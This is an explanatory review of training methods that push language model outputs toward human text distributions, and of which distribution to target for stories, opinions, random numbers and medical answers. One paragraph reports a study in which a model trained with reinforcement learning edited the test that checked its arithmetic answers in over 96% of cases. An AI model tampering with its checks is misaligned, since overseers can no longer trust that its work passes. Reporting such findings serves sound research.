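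EBFT, which needs no test of correctness, solved slightly more problems than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made the model much worse at predicting the reference code, while EBFT made it better. The EBFT model even predicted that code better than the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, which optimises prediction directly. Supervised fine-tuning had evidently stopped well short of the lowest loss it could have reached.

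The advantage was less clear when the training data were raw Python files with no instructions. EBFT again solved more problems than supervised fine-tuning (54.8% against 50.4%), but the two had nearly the same prediction loss (0.499 and 0.501) and feature-matching loss (0.320 and 0.321). By these measures, the gain in accuracy can't have come from a much closer match to the human distribution.

These results concern code and translation, where the range of good answers is narrower than in fiction. Training also sampled completions of only eight tokens. The feature-matching loss stayed lower on longer completions, but eight tokens are too few to tell whether a story's plot resembles that of the previous story.

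The version used in the experiments would also do little to keep stories different from one another. To stop a few strong features from dominating, the researchers rescaled the features, a step known as whitening, using the four completions sampled for each prompt. They also changed the scaling of the alignment term, and they acknowledge that the resulting reward doesn't exactly minimise any particular loss. Their appendix shows that, after whitening, the diversity term penalises only exact repeats among the four completions. Short snippets of code often repeat exactly, but two long stories almost never would.

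Even where repeats are exact, the whitened reward doesn't always give the right proportions. In the 70/30 example, it settles close to the target with four samples per prompt, at about 71.5% A, but with a hundred it would settle near 98%.

### Learning the difference with a discriminator

EBFT fixes its features before training. Adversarial imitation instead trains a second model, the discriminator, to distinguish human text from the language model's text, and rewards the language model for outputs that the discriminator classifies as human. If the language model overuses a name or phrase, the discriminator can learn to associate it with model text, and the reward for using it falls.

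The idea has been hard to get working on long texts. TextGAIL, published in 2021, applied it to language models. When Rosmine tried to reproduce the method, it beat supervised fine-tuning on outputs of 64 tokens, but training became unstable at 1,024 tokens despite many modifications. Rosmine also tried IQLearn, a version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward that would explain the human examples and trains the model on it. IQLearn improved some scores at a fixed temperature, but no single setting beat the best results from supervised fine-tuning. These are one person's attempts, and a different implementation might have done better.

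Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, a July paper, made two main changes. Their method, Verifiable and Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (VARL), gives the discriminator selected features of a text instead of the text itself, and combines its verdict with a separate test of quality. The reward is

pass(y) × D(φ(y), x),

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and pass(y) is 1 if the response passes the test and 0 if it fails. φ is the feature map, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the response. A failed response earns nothing, however human it seems.

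For stories, the test is whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, chooses the generated story over a human one written for the same prompt. The same model also serves as the feature map by writing a short description of each story's plot, characters, coherence, style and originality. The discriminator receives only these descriptions.

### Why the reward peaks at the human distribution

It may seem that a reward for looking human should push the model towards whatever looks most human. It doesn't, provided the discriminator keeps up with the model. Let ρ(z) be the share of human texts with features z and π(z) the model's share. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of human and model texts, its best estimate is

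D(z) = ρ(z) / (ρ(z) + π(z)).

The model produces features z with frequency π(z), so its average reward, leaving the quality test aside, is the sum of ρ(z)π(z)/(ρ(z) + π(z)) over all z. Damani and colleagues rewrite this as

½ − ¼ × the sum over z of (ρ(z) − π(z))² / (ρ(z) + π(z)).

The sum of squares, known as the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The average reward therefore reaches its maximum of one half exactly when they match. The rewards in the 70/30 example are as follows.

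| Model's share of A | D for A | D for B | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.479 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.469 |
| 100% | 0.41 | – | 0.412 |

A gets a higher reward than B when the model underuses A, and a lower one when the model overuses it. If the developers froze the discriminator while the model underused A, it would keep rewarding A more than B until the model wrote only A. They therefore have to retrain the discriminator throughout training.

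The quality test changes what is optimal. The expected reward becomes the pass rate multiplied by the average discriminator reward for the responses that pass. A model that matches the 70/30 split and passes 20% of the time earns 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10. A model that writes only A and passes 25% of the time earns 0.25 × 0.412 = 0.103. Dropping B entirely would therefore increase the expected reward if it raised the pass rate by five percentage points. Damani and colleagues intend quality to come first, which makes sense for code that has to work. For fiction, though, a judge's strong preference for one kind of story can still narrow the output.

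### The story experiment

Damani and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 popular stories from Reddit's writing-prompts forum and tested it on 200 other prompts. They first fine-tuned the model on the human stories, then trained one version further with VARL, one with only the judge's verdict as reward, and one with only the discriminator. GPT-5.5 compared the models' stories with human ones, using different instructions from those given to the training judge. It also labelled each story on 15 features, such as genre, tone, pacing and ending.

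VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, though GPT-5.5 still preferred the human story in more than three-quarters of cases. Training on the judge's verdict alone did marginally better, but the difference may be chance, since a figure of 22% from 200 prompts has a margin of error of about six points. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the win rate and moved the features further from the human distribution, because the stories lost coherence and repeated themselves. The discriminator-only version stayed close to human stories on the labelled features but improved the win rate only slightly.

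The methods differed much more in the range of stories they produced. The model trained on the judge's verdict alone gave more than half its stories an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. About 30% of its stories were labeled overwritten, compared with almost none from the other methods. Its stories also had the lowest feature entropy and the largest total variation distance from human stories. VARL kept the spread of features much closer to that of human stories, with nearly the same win rate.

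The comparison somewhat favours VARL because the description given to the discriminator covers tone, descriptive richness, plot structure, originality and coherence, which are all among the 15 test features. The experiment shows that the method can match properties named in the description, but it provides no evidence about other properties, such as how often the same character names recur or the rhythm of sentences.

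Giving the discriminator the full story would remove this limit, but when Damani and colleagues tried it, training became less stable and the judge's reward was lower. The discriminator relied heavily on length, and the length of the language model's stories swung widely as the model adjusted. This fits Rosmine's trouble with TextGAIL on long texts, since a discriminator given the whole text can distinguish human from model writing by the most superficial difference.

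Other measures helped keep VARL stable. The researchers trained the discriminator alone for the first 20 steps, then updated it only when its accuracy on new stories fell below 80%. They also kept training it on older outputs, so that the language model couldn't return to patterns the discriminator could no longer detect. They say they reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

### Could a KL penalty do the same job?

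Damani and colleagues tested whether penalizing divergence from a model fine-tuned on human stories is enough to keep the output human. They trained on the judge's verdict with KL penalties of β = 0, 0.001 and 0.01. A stronger penalty kept the stories closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate, and even the strongest left them further from the human distribution than VARL did with a β of 0.001.

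A short calculation shows why the penalty is weak. Suppose the reference model writes ominous stories 10% of the time, and training raises that to 50% without changing how the model writes either kind. The KL divergence for a whole story is

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.51.

With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.005, while a winning story gets a reward of 1. If an ominous tone raises the chance of winning by two percentage points, increasing the share of ominous stories by 40 percentage points adds 0.008 to the average reward, which is more than the penalty. A much larger β would prevent this shift, but would also block the improvements the developer wants.

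The same paper contains a clearer failure of the KL penalty. In an arithmetic task, the model could edit the test that checked its answer. When trained with reinforcement learning after fine-tuning, it cheated more than 96% of the time with every KL penalty tried. When trained with VARL, it cheated about 1% of the time, because the discriminator learned to recognise tampered tests. A tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating, and a model that matched their distribution would have cheated at that rate, so the quality test and the course of training must have mattered as well as the target distribution.

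In bug fixing, VARL also raised the share of programs fixed from 50% to 65% while keeping its edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on test results alone reached similar accuracy, but by rewriting the programs.

### Distribution Fine Tuning

Rosmine's own method, Distribution Fine Tuning (DFT), is the most directly aimed at making general prose human-like. Rosmine trained it on web documents and tested it on 2,000 others. Each prompt specified a style, a purpose and a target length, and three-quarters also included an outline with the facts and quotations to use.

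The three main measures Rosmine reports are MMD on embeddings, token-frequency distance, and a judge score. The judge score is twice the rate at which GPT-5.4 mini preferred the model's text to the human text, so a score of 1 means the judge chose each equally often. Rosmine compares DFT, which had to use the same settings for all three measures, with the best result supervised fine-tuning achieved on each measure at any setting.

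| Model | MMD | Judge score | Token-frequency distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, supervised | 0.047 | 0.27 | 0.0040 |
| 4 billion, DFT | 0.025 | 0.40 | 0.0042 |
| 8 billion, supervised | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.0040 |
| 8 billion, DFT | 0.023 | 0.56 | 0.0031 |
| 14 billion, supervised | 0.037 | 0.49 | 0.0039 |
| 14 billion, DFT | 0.018 | 0.80 | 0.0036 |

DFT roughly halved MMD at every model size and raised the judge score substantially. Token frequencies improved less, and not at all in the smallest model. Texts written for different prompts also shared fewer phrases. On a standard overlap measure, the 14-billion-parameter DFT model scored 0.063, close to the human 0.061, while supervised fine-tuning scored 0.079. In 18.6% of texts, three sentences in a row started with the same word, also close to the human 17.4%.

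A high judge score doesn't show that a model's texts resemble human writing. GPT-5.4 scored 1.96 on the same test, meaning that the judge preferred its texts to human ones 98% of the time, but its MMD was 0.11, about six times DFT's. Rosmine warns that language-model judges tend to favour machine-written text. DFT's gain also varied across seven other judges, from 11% with GPT-5.5 to 142% with a Claude model.

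DFT also produces non-English characters in 8.1% of its texts, compared with 0.1% of human texts. Supervised fine-tuning at a temperature of 0.7 produced them in only 1% of texts, but its texts were much more repetitive. A reader would immediately notice a Chinese character in an English article, but one character hardly changes the article's embedding or the overall token frequencies, so neither distance reflects the problem. Rosmine also acknowledges that a statistical test can still distinguish DFT's token frequencies from human ones.

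Rosmine sells DFT as a model-training service and has not published the algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell why it works. The post says only that training operates on the distribution of outputs instead of on individual texts. If the undisclosed loss resembles MMD, some of the improvement in MMD would follow automatically. Other researchers can try the online demonstration, but they can't reproduce the training or find out which part of it matters. The results also don't extend to fiction yet, since the training texts were mostly blogs and news articles, and Rosmine expects the model to be weaker at creative writing.

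## Which distribution to match

Rosmine trained models to match web documents, and Damani and colleagues matched popular Reddit stories. Neither training method determines which writing to match. A developer who wants a model to write as people do must choose which people and which writing, and that choice depends partly on values. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, diagnose a wide range of faults by comparing the distribution a model produces with the one it should match. They note that the comparison is only as reliable as the definition of the reference distribution.

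### Five targets and four requests

There are at least five candidates. The first is all human text, which pretraining approximates and in which people who publish more count for more. The second and third narrow this to one register or to selected text, such as published fiction or the writing of experts. The fourth is the spread of answers a population would give if everyone in it answered. The fifth ignores human frequencies and gives every acceptable answer the same probability.

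These targets can demand very different behaviour from a model, depending on the request.

| Target | Random number from 1 to 10 | Bedtime story | Contested political question | Medical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human text | Numbers as often as people write them | Every kind of story, good and bad | Views weighted by how much their holders write | Sound advice mixed with folklore |
| One register | Even for lottery results, uneven for forum replies | Children's stories | One side in an opinion column, several in an encyclopedia | Cautious advice, if the register is patient leaflets |
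| Selected or expert text | Even, if taken from a table of random digits | Stories that editors chose | The views of specialists | The best available evidence |
| A population's answers | Too many sevens | The stories parents would tell | Views weighted by support | Common misconceptions included |
| Even spread | Correct by definition | Depends on how the developer sorts stories | Majority and minority views equally often | Strong and weak treatments equally often |

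For the random number, the right target is an even distribution, not the distribution of human answers. In four studies pooled by psychologists, 28.4% of 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9 chose 7. Ansari (2026) cites those studies in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* and calculates the exact probability that open models give to each number. Error was measured as the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution even. Instruction tuning increased this error in all 15 pairs of models tested, so the models trained only to predict human text were closer to the right target than those trained to be helpful. For numbers from 1 to 30, the error rose from 0.135 to 0.966 in one small Gemma model, which put practically all its probability on 17. The tuned models weren't simply copying people either, since they almost never chose multiples of ten, a habit that the psychologists' account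 of human choices doesn't include.

Stating the target in the prompt doesn't solve the problem. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found that models could describe a requested distribution correctly and still fail to draw from it. Models asked to pick evenly from five game controls favoured "up", but they favoured "left" and "right" when the same controls were listed in a different order. A chatbot that can run code can easily avoid this by calling a random number generator.

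A bedtime story has no such generator. Register is a better starting point, because children's stories have their own length, vocabulary and kinds of ending. But a model can match a register on average and still miss its range. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles, or the titles of forum questions, and had them write the rest. They compared the results with the originals on five measures of readability and sentence structure. The Llama models' texts varied less than the human texts in 14 of the 15 combinations of measure and source, and unusually complex sentences were often rarer in them.

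The register also doesn't determine who appears in the story. Hu and colleagues cite a finding that one Mistral model used the name Avery about 40 times as often as its frequency in the US population would predict. Matching American name statistics would correct that for American families, but a child in Lagos would need names drawn from a different population.

An even spread avoids choosing a population, but the result depends on how the categories are divided. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out that splitting one perspective into two increases its influence under equal weighting, even though nobody has changed their mind. The same happens with stories. If a developer's list is dragons, pirates and talking animals, a third of the stories will be about talking animals. If the list divides the animals into bears, foxes and rabbits, their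 share rises to 60%.

For a medical question, the relevant frequencies are those of illnesses rather than answers. Suppose a symptom has a harmless cause in 95% of patients and a dangerous one in 5%. A model that named one cause per answer, in those proportions, would fail to mention the dangerous cause to 19 patients in 20. Each answer should instead give both causes and say how likely they are. Expert text is the natural source for such answers, although experts also disagree. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) found that language models gave balanced answers to unsettled questions but took sides when they acted as judges. For example, the judges tended to say that cranberry juice does not help prevent urinary infections. Using such a judge as the reward could train a model to stop giving balanced answers.

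### Several views in one answer, or one view at a time

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to reflect disagreement. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. It has Overton pluralism if a single response sets out all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. A model has steerable pluralism if it can faithfully adopt a requested perspective, which is close to the goal of conditioning rewards on community.

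*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found six distinct views on gun control in a sample of Americans, about 61% of whom wanted stricter laws. If 100 people asked a distributionally pluralistic model about gun control, about 61 would get a case for stricter laws. If the model instead picked among the six views with equal probability, only about 17 would. An Overton-pluralistic model would describe all six views to each person.

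The right choice depends on the use. A researcher who wants to simulate an opinion poll needs the first approach. A voter who asks once is better served by the second, Overton pluralism, because, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues, no single user sees the spread of a model's outputs across all users. Overton pluralism can create false balance by presenting a fringe view as equal to a widely held one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. Overton pluralism also requires room for several answers, so it can't be the standard for most fiction, where a writer has to choose one plot for a bedtime story and one name for a character.

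Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured Overton pluralism by asking 1,208 Americans whether they felt represented by answers from eight models of that time. The participants also wrote down their own views and voted on each other's statements. The researchers grouped participants by their votes and counted a view as covered if its holders rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. The models covered between 35% and 41% of the views, whereas covering exactly one view per question would have scored 17%. Neutrality was not a good substitute for coverage, since among the seven models with scores on both, those that covered more views tended to strike other raters as more politically slanted. Seven models are too few to establish the pattern, however.

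Alignment may replace one kind of pluralism with the other. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) sampled five answers to each of 434 contested questions from Llama 2, before and after alignment. GPT-4 classified each answer as yes, no, both or other. The original model mostly took one side, but which side often changed between samples. The aligned model usually presented both sides, consistently across samples, and its answers were about eleven times as long. On a second set of open-ended questions, the material that appeared only in the original model's answers was usually unhelpful. Lake and colleagues concluded that alignment had mostly removed poor material and gathered the rest into one response.

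That explanation can't apply when a response has room for only one idea. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked eight families of open models for a one-sentence solution to climate change, in 64 wordings with 50 samples of each. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger post-trained models as in the smaller pretrained ones. Mentions of nuclear energy, social and political change, and alternative economic systems all became rarer. On poverty and homelessness, the odds of mentioning universal basic income rose about 27-fold, while the odds of mentioning landlord reform fell about 22-fold.

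Many of the prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution, so a model that always names the option it rates highest has arguably done what the user asked. Peter and colleagues also accept that a narrower range of answers can be an improvement, and warn against pursuing diversity for its own sake. But their results show that Lake and colleagues' reassuring finding depends on long answers. Even with long answers, the range may depend on the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models covered fewer views once a user revealed their own.

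### Training towards a population's answers

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) trained models to match many kinds of distributions. They assembled more than 90 tasks, including survey answers, individual people's preferences, poems in a given form and draws from random processes. Each training sequence has a description of the task, followed by many examples in random order. Training applies the ordinary fine-tuning loss only to the outputs and uses the data once, which limits memorisation.

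The model has to predict the first output from the description alone, so it minimizes its loss by giving each plausible answer the right probability. Later outputs follow several examples, so the model can also learn to adjust those probabilities to fit the examples. The researchers left the description out of a fifth of the sequences, so the model had only the examples to use.

They applied the method to pretrained Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and tested them on new data. The table gives averages over the three families. The first column uses Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL divergence. The other two give the number of distinct correct answers to requests that have many possible correct answers, such as requests whose answers a program can check.

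| | Divergence from target answers | Distinct correct answers in 100 attempts | Same, after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.083 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.228 | 11.7 | 20.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 | 49.2 |

Instruction tuning nearly tripled the divergence. Spectrum Tuning brought it slightly below the pretrained level, with a significant improvement in 10 of 21 comparisons and a significant loss in one. It helped more with usability, since the pretrained models produced few correct answers without examples. The choice of training data also mattered, as the distributional tasks gave a divergence of 0.086, while the same number of sequences from ordinary tasks with one right answer gave 0.111.

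Models trained with this method did worse than instruction-tuned ones on general benchmarks, and they often ignored specific instructions, such as a limit of five words. Most of the target distributions also covered only a handful of short answers, which makes them very different from the distribution of human short stories.

A later experiment shows how much harder stories are. Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, had models assign a gender to people in 39 occupations. The target was either the real share of men and women in each job or an even split. Their method makes the model first produce a hidden marker, such as one for "female", and then write a response to fit it. A KL loss trains the marker's probability to match the target, and a preference loss trains the response to agree with the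 marker.

On short answers about gender, race and sentiment, the method reduced the average gap between actual and target shares from 0.267 to 0.085 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.135. DPO raised it to 0.333, and when the target was an even split between men and women, the DPO-trained model gave the same gender every time for a given job. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to DPO's tendency to favor a single best response. But with equal numbers of preferences in each direction, DPO's ideal solution would keep the starting model's proportions, so the collapse probably came from the training process.

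When the models wrote stories about a day in a worker's life, the method barely changed the gender split. For the same Qwen model and an even target for American jobs, the gap was 0.38 before and after. The method did better with the stories' sentiment, where the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.32. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model's associations between jobs and genders become harder to override as the text gets longer.

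Even a good match to a population can conceal errors. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equal groups, one 80% in favour of a proposal and the other 20%. A model that swapped the two groups' opinions would still match the overall 50–50 split. They also describe a population that splits 70, 20 and 10 between three answers. A model that gives the first two 70% and 30% of the time is only 10 percentage points out, but it never gives the answer that one person in ten holds. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that any fixed distribution of opinion goes out of date as people change their minds, and hides how they came to hold their opinions.

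### When the reader's group is unknown

The example of plain, middling and literary prose shows what matching a population can achieve. If a model samples the styles in proportion to readers' first choices (45% plain, 45% literary and 10% middling), a reader gets their favourite with probability

0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.415.

The table compares this with other policies. The last column assumes that each reader sees two drafts, sampled independently.

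| Policy | Readers who get their favourite | Readers who get their least favourite | Favourite among two drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always middling (the pooled winner) | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Always plain | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Match first choices | 41.5% | 45% | 64.7% |
| Even spread over the three | 33.3% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Reward that knows the reader's group | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Matching gives four times as many readers their favourite style as the pooled winner does, but it gives 45% of them the style they like least, which the pooled winner never does. As in the earlier 60/40 example, always giving one popular response does slightly better than matching when readers see one draft and worse when they see two. If the model knows the reader's group, it can give that group's favourite instead of choosing at random. Matching therefore helps most when the group is unknown and each reader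 sees several outputs.

### Objections to human text as a standard

Most human writing isn't very good, so a model that matches it will be mediocre most of the time. The model will reproduce brilliant stories as well as dull ones, rather than averaging them, but only at their natural rates. If one story in 20 is excellent, a reader would need 14 attempts for an even chance of getting one. Developers could instead train on selected text or add a quality test like the one in Damani and colleagues' method, but both bring back a judge. An editor's selection reflects the editor's own narrow taste, and a model that matches it will reproduce that taste along with the quality.

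Human text also contains errors and prejudice. Jiang and colleagues accept that real-world proportions are essential where accurate statistics matter, as in medical diagnosis, but can entrench inequality when the subject is occupations, so they conclude that the target has to depend on the application. In their data, though, the model's output was more skewed than reality even without further training. Women are 21% of American software developers, but only 8% of the developers in the model's output were women, and ordinary fine-tuning lowered that to 2%. Matching the real proportions would have reduced the stereotype, and an even split, which might suit a children's book, would have removed it. For opinions, Sorensen and colleagues suggest limiting the distribution to reasonable answers, so that a view isn't repeated merely because it is common. Someone then has to decide what is reasonable,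 and Peter and colleagues admit that looking at one subject at a time makes that question more concrete but doesn't answer it.

A model's whole output should be compared with the work of a large group of writers, even though each story should read as the work of one. A novelist who opens every book with the weather has a harmless habit, because readers can turn to other novelists. A model with the same habit repeats it for millions of people, many of whom use no other model. This favours matching a broad collection of good writing over the work of a single excellent author, and it may justify more variety than any one register's current writers provide.

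A more radical criticism is that taste shouldn't be averaged, because the only preferences worth learning are those of the person reading. People like different things, so a larger or more expert panel of judges only changes which compromise the model learns. The compromise gets worse as selection gets stricter, because two readers may agree on which of two stories is competent but are much less likely to pick the same favourite out of 10,000. A developer who doesn't record which rater made which choice can't measure how much of the disagreement comes from differences in personal taste.

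The criticism applies more strongly to a pooled reward than to matching, which keeps each taste at its own frequency instead of blending them. It also goes too far if readers share some standards, as the best reward model's score on WritingPreferenceBench suggests. But the gap between 41.5% and 100% in the example supports its main point, and a model should use evidence of a reader's taste when it has enough. It has no such evidence for new users, and a magazine story has many readers with different tastes. Even with a reward fitted perfectly to one parent's taste, a model that simply maximised it could produce the same bedtime story every night.

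## What is gained and lost against standard preference optimisation

A parent who asks for one bedtime story gains nothing from the other stories the model could have told. If a narrow model's usual story is better than a varied model's average one, that parent is better off with the narrow model. Variety is worth some loss in average quality when people can choose among several outputs, or when many people each need a different one.

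### One answer or the best of many

Sameness can harm even a user who sees only one reply, if that reply is worth less when others receive it too. The Hechinger Report describes a study in which researchers gave 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. Models from different companies often gave indistinguishable answers, with the same metaphors, sentence structures and punctuation. One request came from a graduate student who wanted new ideas for a thesis on the social theorist André Gorz. An idea is little use for a thesis if every other student has received it, and switching to another company's model would probably not help. A letter to a landlord, by contrast, is just as useful if many other tenants have sent the same one.

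Coverage is more generally useful when a system generates several responses and keeps one. In best-of-N sampling, for example, a reward model scores N responses to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Suppose the scores of two models' stories are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a focused model, and a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for a varied model. The best of N stories from each model then has the following expected score.

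| Stories sampled | Focused model | Varied model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.53 |
| 16 | 1.88 | 2.27 |
| 64 | 2.17 | 2.84 |

The focused model is clearly better for a single story, the two models are about equal for samples of four, and the varied model is better for larger samples.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, point out that standard training raises the average score, while best-of-N depends on the highest scores a model can reach. Training directly for the best of 128 responses would require at least 128 samples for every prompt, which is expensive. Their method, Tail-Extrapolated Advantage (TEA), uses 64 or fewer. It takes the top quarter of the scores, assumes that they follow the upper end of a bell curve, and estimates the expected best of 128 as

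average of the top quarter + 2.7 × standard deviation of the top quarter.

Training then raises this estimate. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about the best four of 64 responses receive positive credit.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on general instruction-following prompts and tested it on 250 others. The table gives the reward model's average score for the best response. Plain GRPO here leaves out the usual division by the standard deviation, which normalised GRPO includes.

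| Responses sampled | GRPO | Normalised GRPO | TEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.13 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 6.73 | 7.69 | 8.24 |
| 64 | 11.03 | 12.00 | 12.57 |
| 256 | 13.27 | 14.21 | 14.75 |

TEA scored highest even for a single response, so it did not sacrifice ordinary quality in this experiment. Its lead over normalised GRPO grew from 0.13 for one response to about 0.55 for eight or more, as the theory predicts. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, its lead over plain GRPO grew from 0.80 for one response to 3.54 for 128.

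The same reward model supplied the training rewards and the test scores, which favours whichever method exploits it best. When Li and colleagues asked a separate language model, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, to compare best-of-128 responses, it chose TEA's over plain GRPO's for 60.8% of prompts. It chose TEA's over normalised GRPO's for 54.4%, which is within the range of chance for 250 prompts. The study included no human readers and no fiction.

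Best-of-N sampling helps only if the selector can identify the better samples. On WritingPreferenceBench, standard reward models picked the piece that annotators preferred only 52.7% of the time. If the selector does no better than chance, its pick is a random draw, and the focused model in the example stays ahead however many stories the system samples.

A selector trained specifically to judge writing quality can do better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained Writing Quality Reward Models (WQRM) on writing judgements that include professional writers' edits of machine-written text. The best model reached 74% accuracy on a benchmark of 4,729 judgements. When WQRM ranked several machine-written revisions of a draft, nine experienced writers preferred the selected version 66% of the time, and 72.2% when the score gap exceeded one point. Selecting revisions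 this way takes less compute than retraining the language model.

WQRM still gives each text one score for all readers, so using it to select among a model's samples can reduce the variety of what readers see. Suppose a model writes two kinds of story equally often, and WQRM always scores the first kind slightly higher. If it picks the best of eight samples, it returns the second kind only when all eight are of that kind, which has a 1 in 256 chance of happening.

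This effect doesn't occur when readers choose between drafts themselves. In the example of plain, middling and literary prose, four drafts from a model that matches the distribution of readers' first choices include the reader's favourite style 85% of the time. A model that always writes plain prose gives 45% of readers their favourite style, however many drafts they see.

### Creativity against accuracy

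Rewards can conflict within a single response as well as across many. Invented details are errors in a summary but make up much of a story. In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this conflict by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with different combinations of two rewards. One penalised hallucinations, meaning statements the supplied source doesn't support. The other rewarded writing that a reward model preferred to a reference answer.

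| Training | Summaries with hallucinations | Answers with hallucinations | Creative-writing score | Score on hard general prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34% | 3.29% | 16.95% | 11.16% |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72% | 0.98% | 9.74% | 5.29% |
| Writing reward only | 24.31% | 2.66% | 43.35% | 11.45% |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73% | 0.90% | 28.83% | 5.63% |
| HARPO | 1.08% | 1.02% | 27.54% | 12.35% |

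Training only against hallucinations nearly eliminated them, but it cut the creative-writing score by more than 40% and halved the score on general prompts. The model trained only for creative writing more than doubled its creative-writing score, but about a quarter of its summaries contained unsupported statements. Its responses to the summarisation test also grew steadily longer during training, so length may account for part of its high writing score.

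HARPO gives a response 1 point plus its writing reward if the reward model detects no unsupported passage. Otherwise the response gets no writing reward, and its score is minus the share of its text that is unsupported. A 200-word summary with 20 unsupported words therefore scores −0.1. Training starts with 95% creative prompts and ends with 5%.

The order of training may matter more than the rule for combining rewards. When Yu and colleagues kept the mix of prompts constant, 4.09% of HARPO's summaries contained hallucinations and its creative score was 23.65%, both worse than with simple averaging of the rewards. When they ended training with creative prompts, the creative score rose to 34.30%, but 9.64% of summaries contained hallucinations. Simple averaging already ranks every clean response above every flawed one, because clean responses score at least ½ and flawed ones score less. That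 could explain why withholding the writing reward adds little by itself.

Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once and used the same reward model for training and for judging hallucination rates. The reward model's preference data on writing came from Arena-Hard-v2.0, the benchmark that also supplied the creative-writing test, so the writing scores may be too favourable. They also did not compare HARPO with an obvious alternative, a conditional reward that penalises invention in summaries but not in stories.

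### Expert and general readers

Most evidence for distribution matching on prose comes from language-model judges. The best evidence from human readers concerns a very narrow target, a single author's work. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had 28 writers, nearly all from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each excerpt of up to 450 words, the writers received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

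GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote excerpts from the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They divided the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into its author's words. They left out the passages that the writers and models would later imitate.

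The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The odds ratios below are the odds of choosing the AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA-trained | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29% chose AI) | 8.16 (74%) |
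| MFA-trained | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

An odds ratio of 8.16 means that readers chose the AI excerpt about 74% of the time, which is about 2.9 times as often as the human excerpt, not eight times. The odds are about 2.9 for the AI excerpt and 0.35 for the human one, and dividing the first by the second gives roughly 8. The percentages for the fine-tuned models are the study's own estimates, and those for the prompted models come from the same conversion.

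In a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were only prompted, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. These figures look more dramatic because they are majority votes among three experts. If each expert independently chose the AI excerpt 27% of the time, a majority would choose the human one about 82% of the time, so the two papers agree.

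The results for prompted models show that pooling can hide disagreement between expert and general readers. MFA-trained readers rejected the AI excerpts on quality nearly three times in four, while general readers mildly preferred them. If all 544 readers counted equally, the AI excerpts would win about 56% of the comparisons. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to favour prose that the experts mostly disliked.

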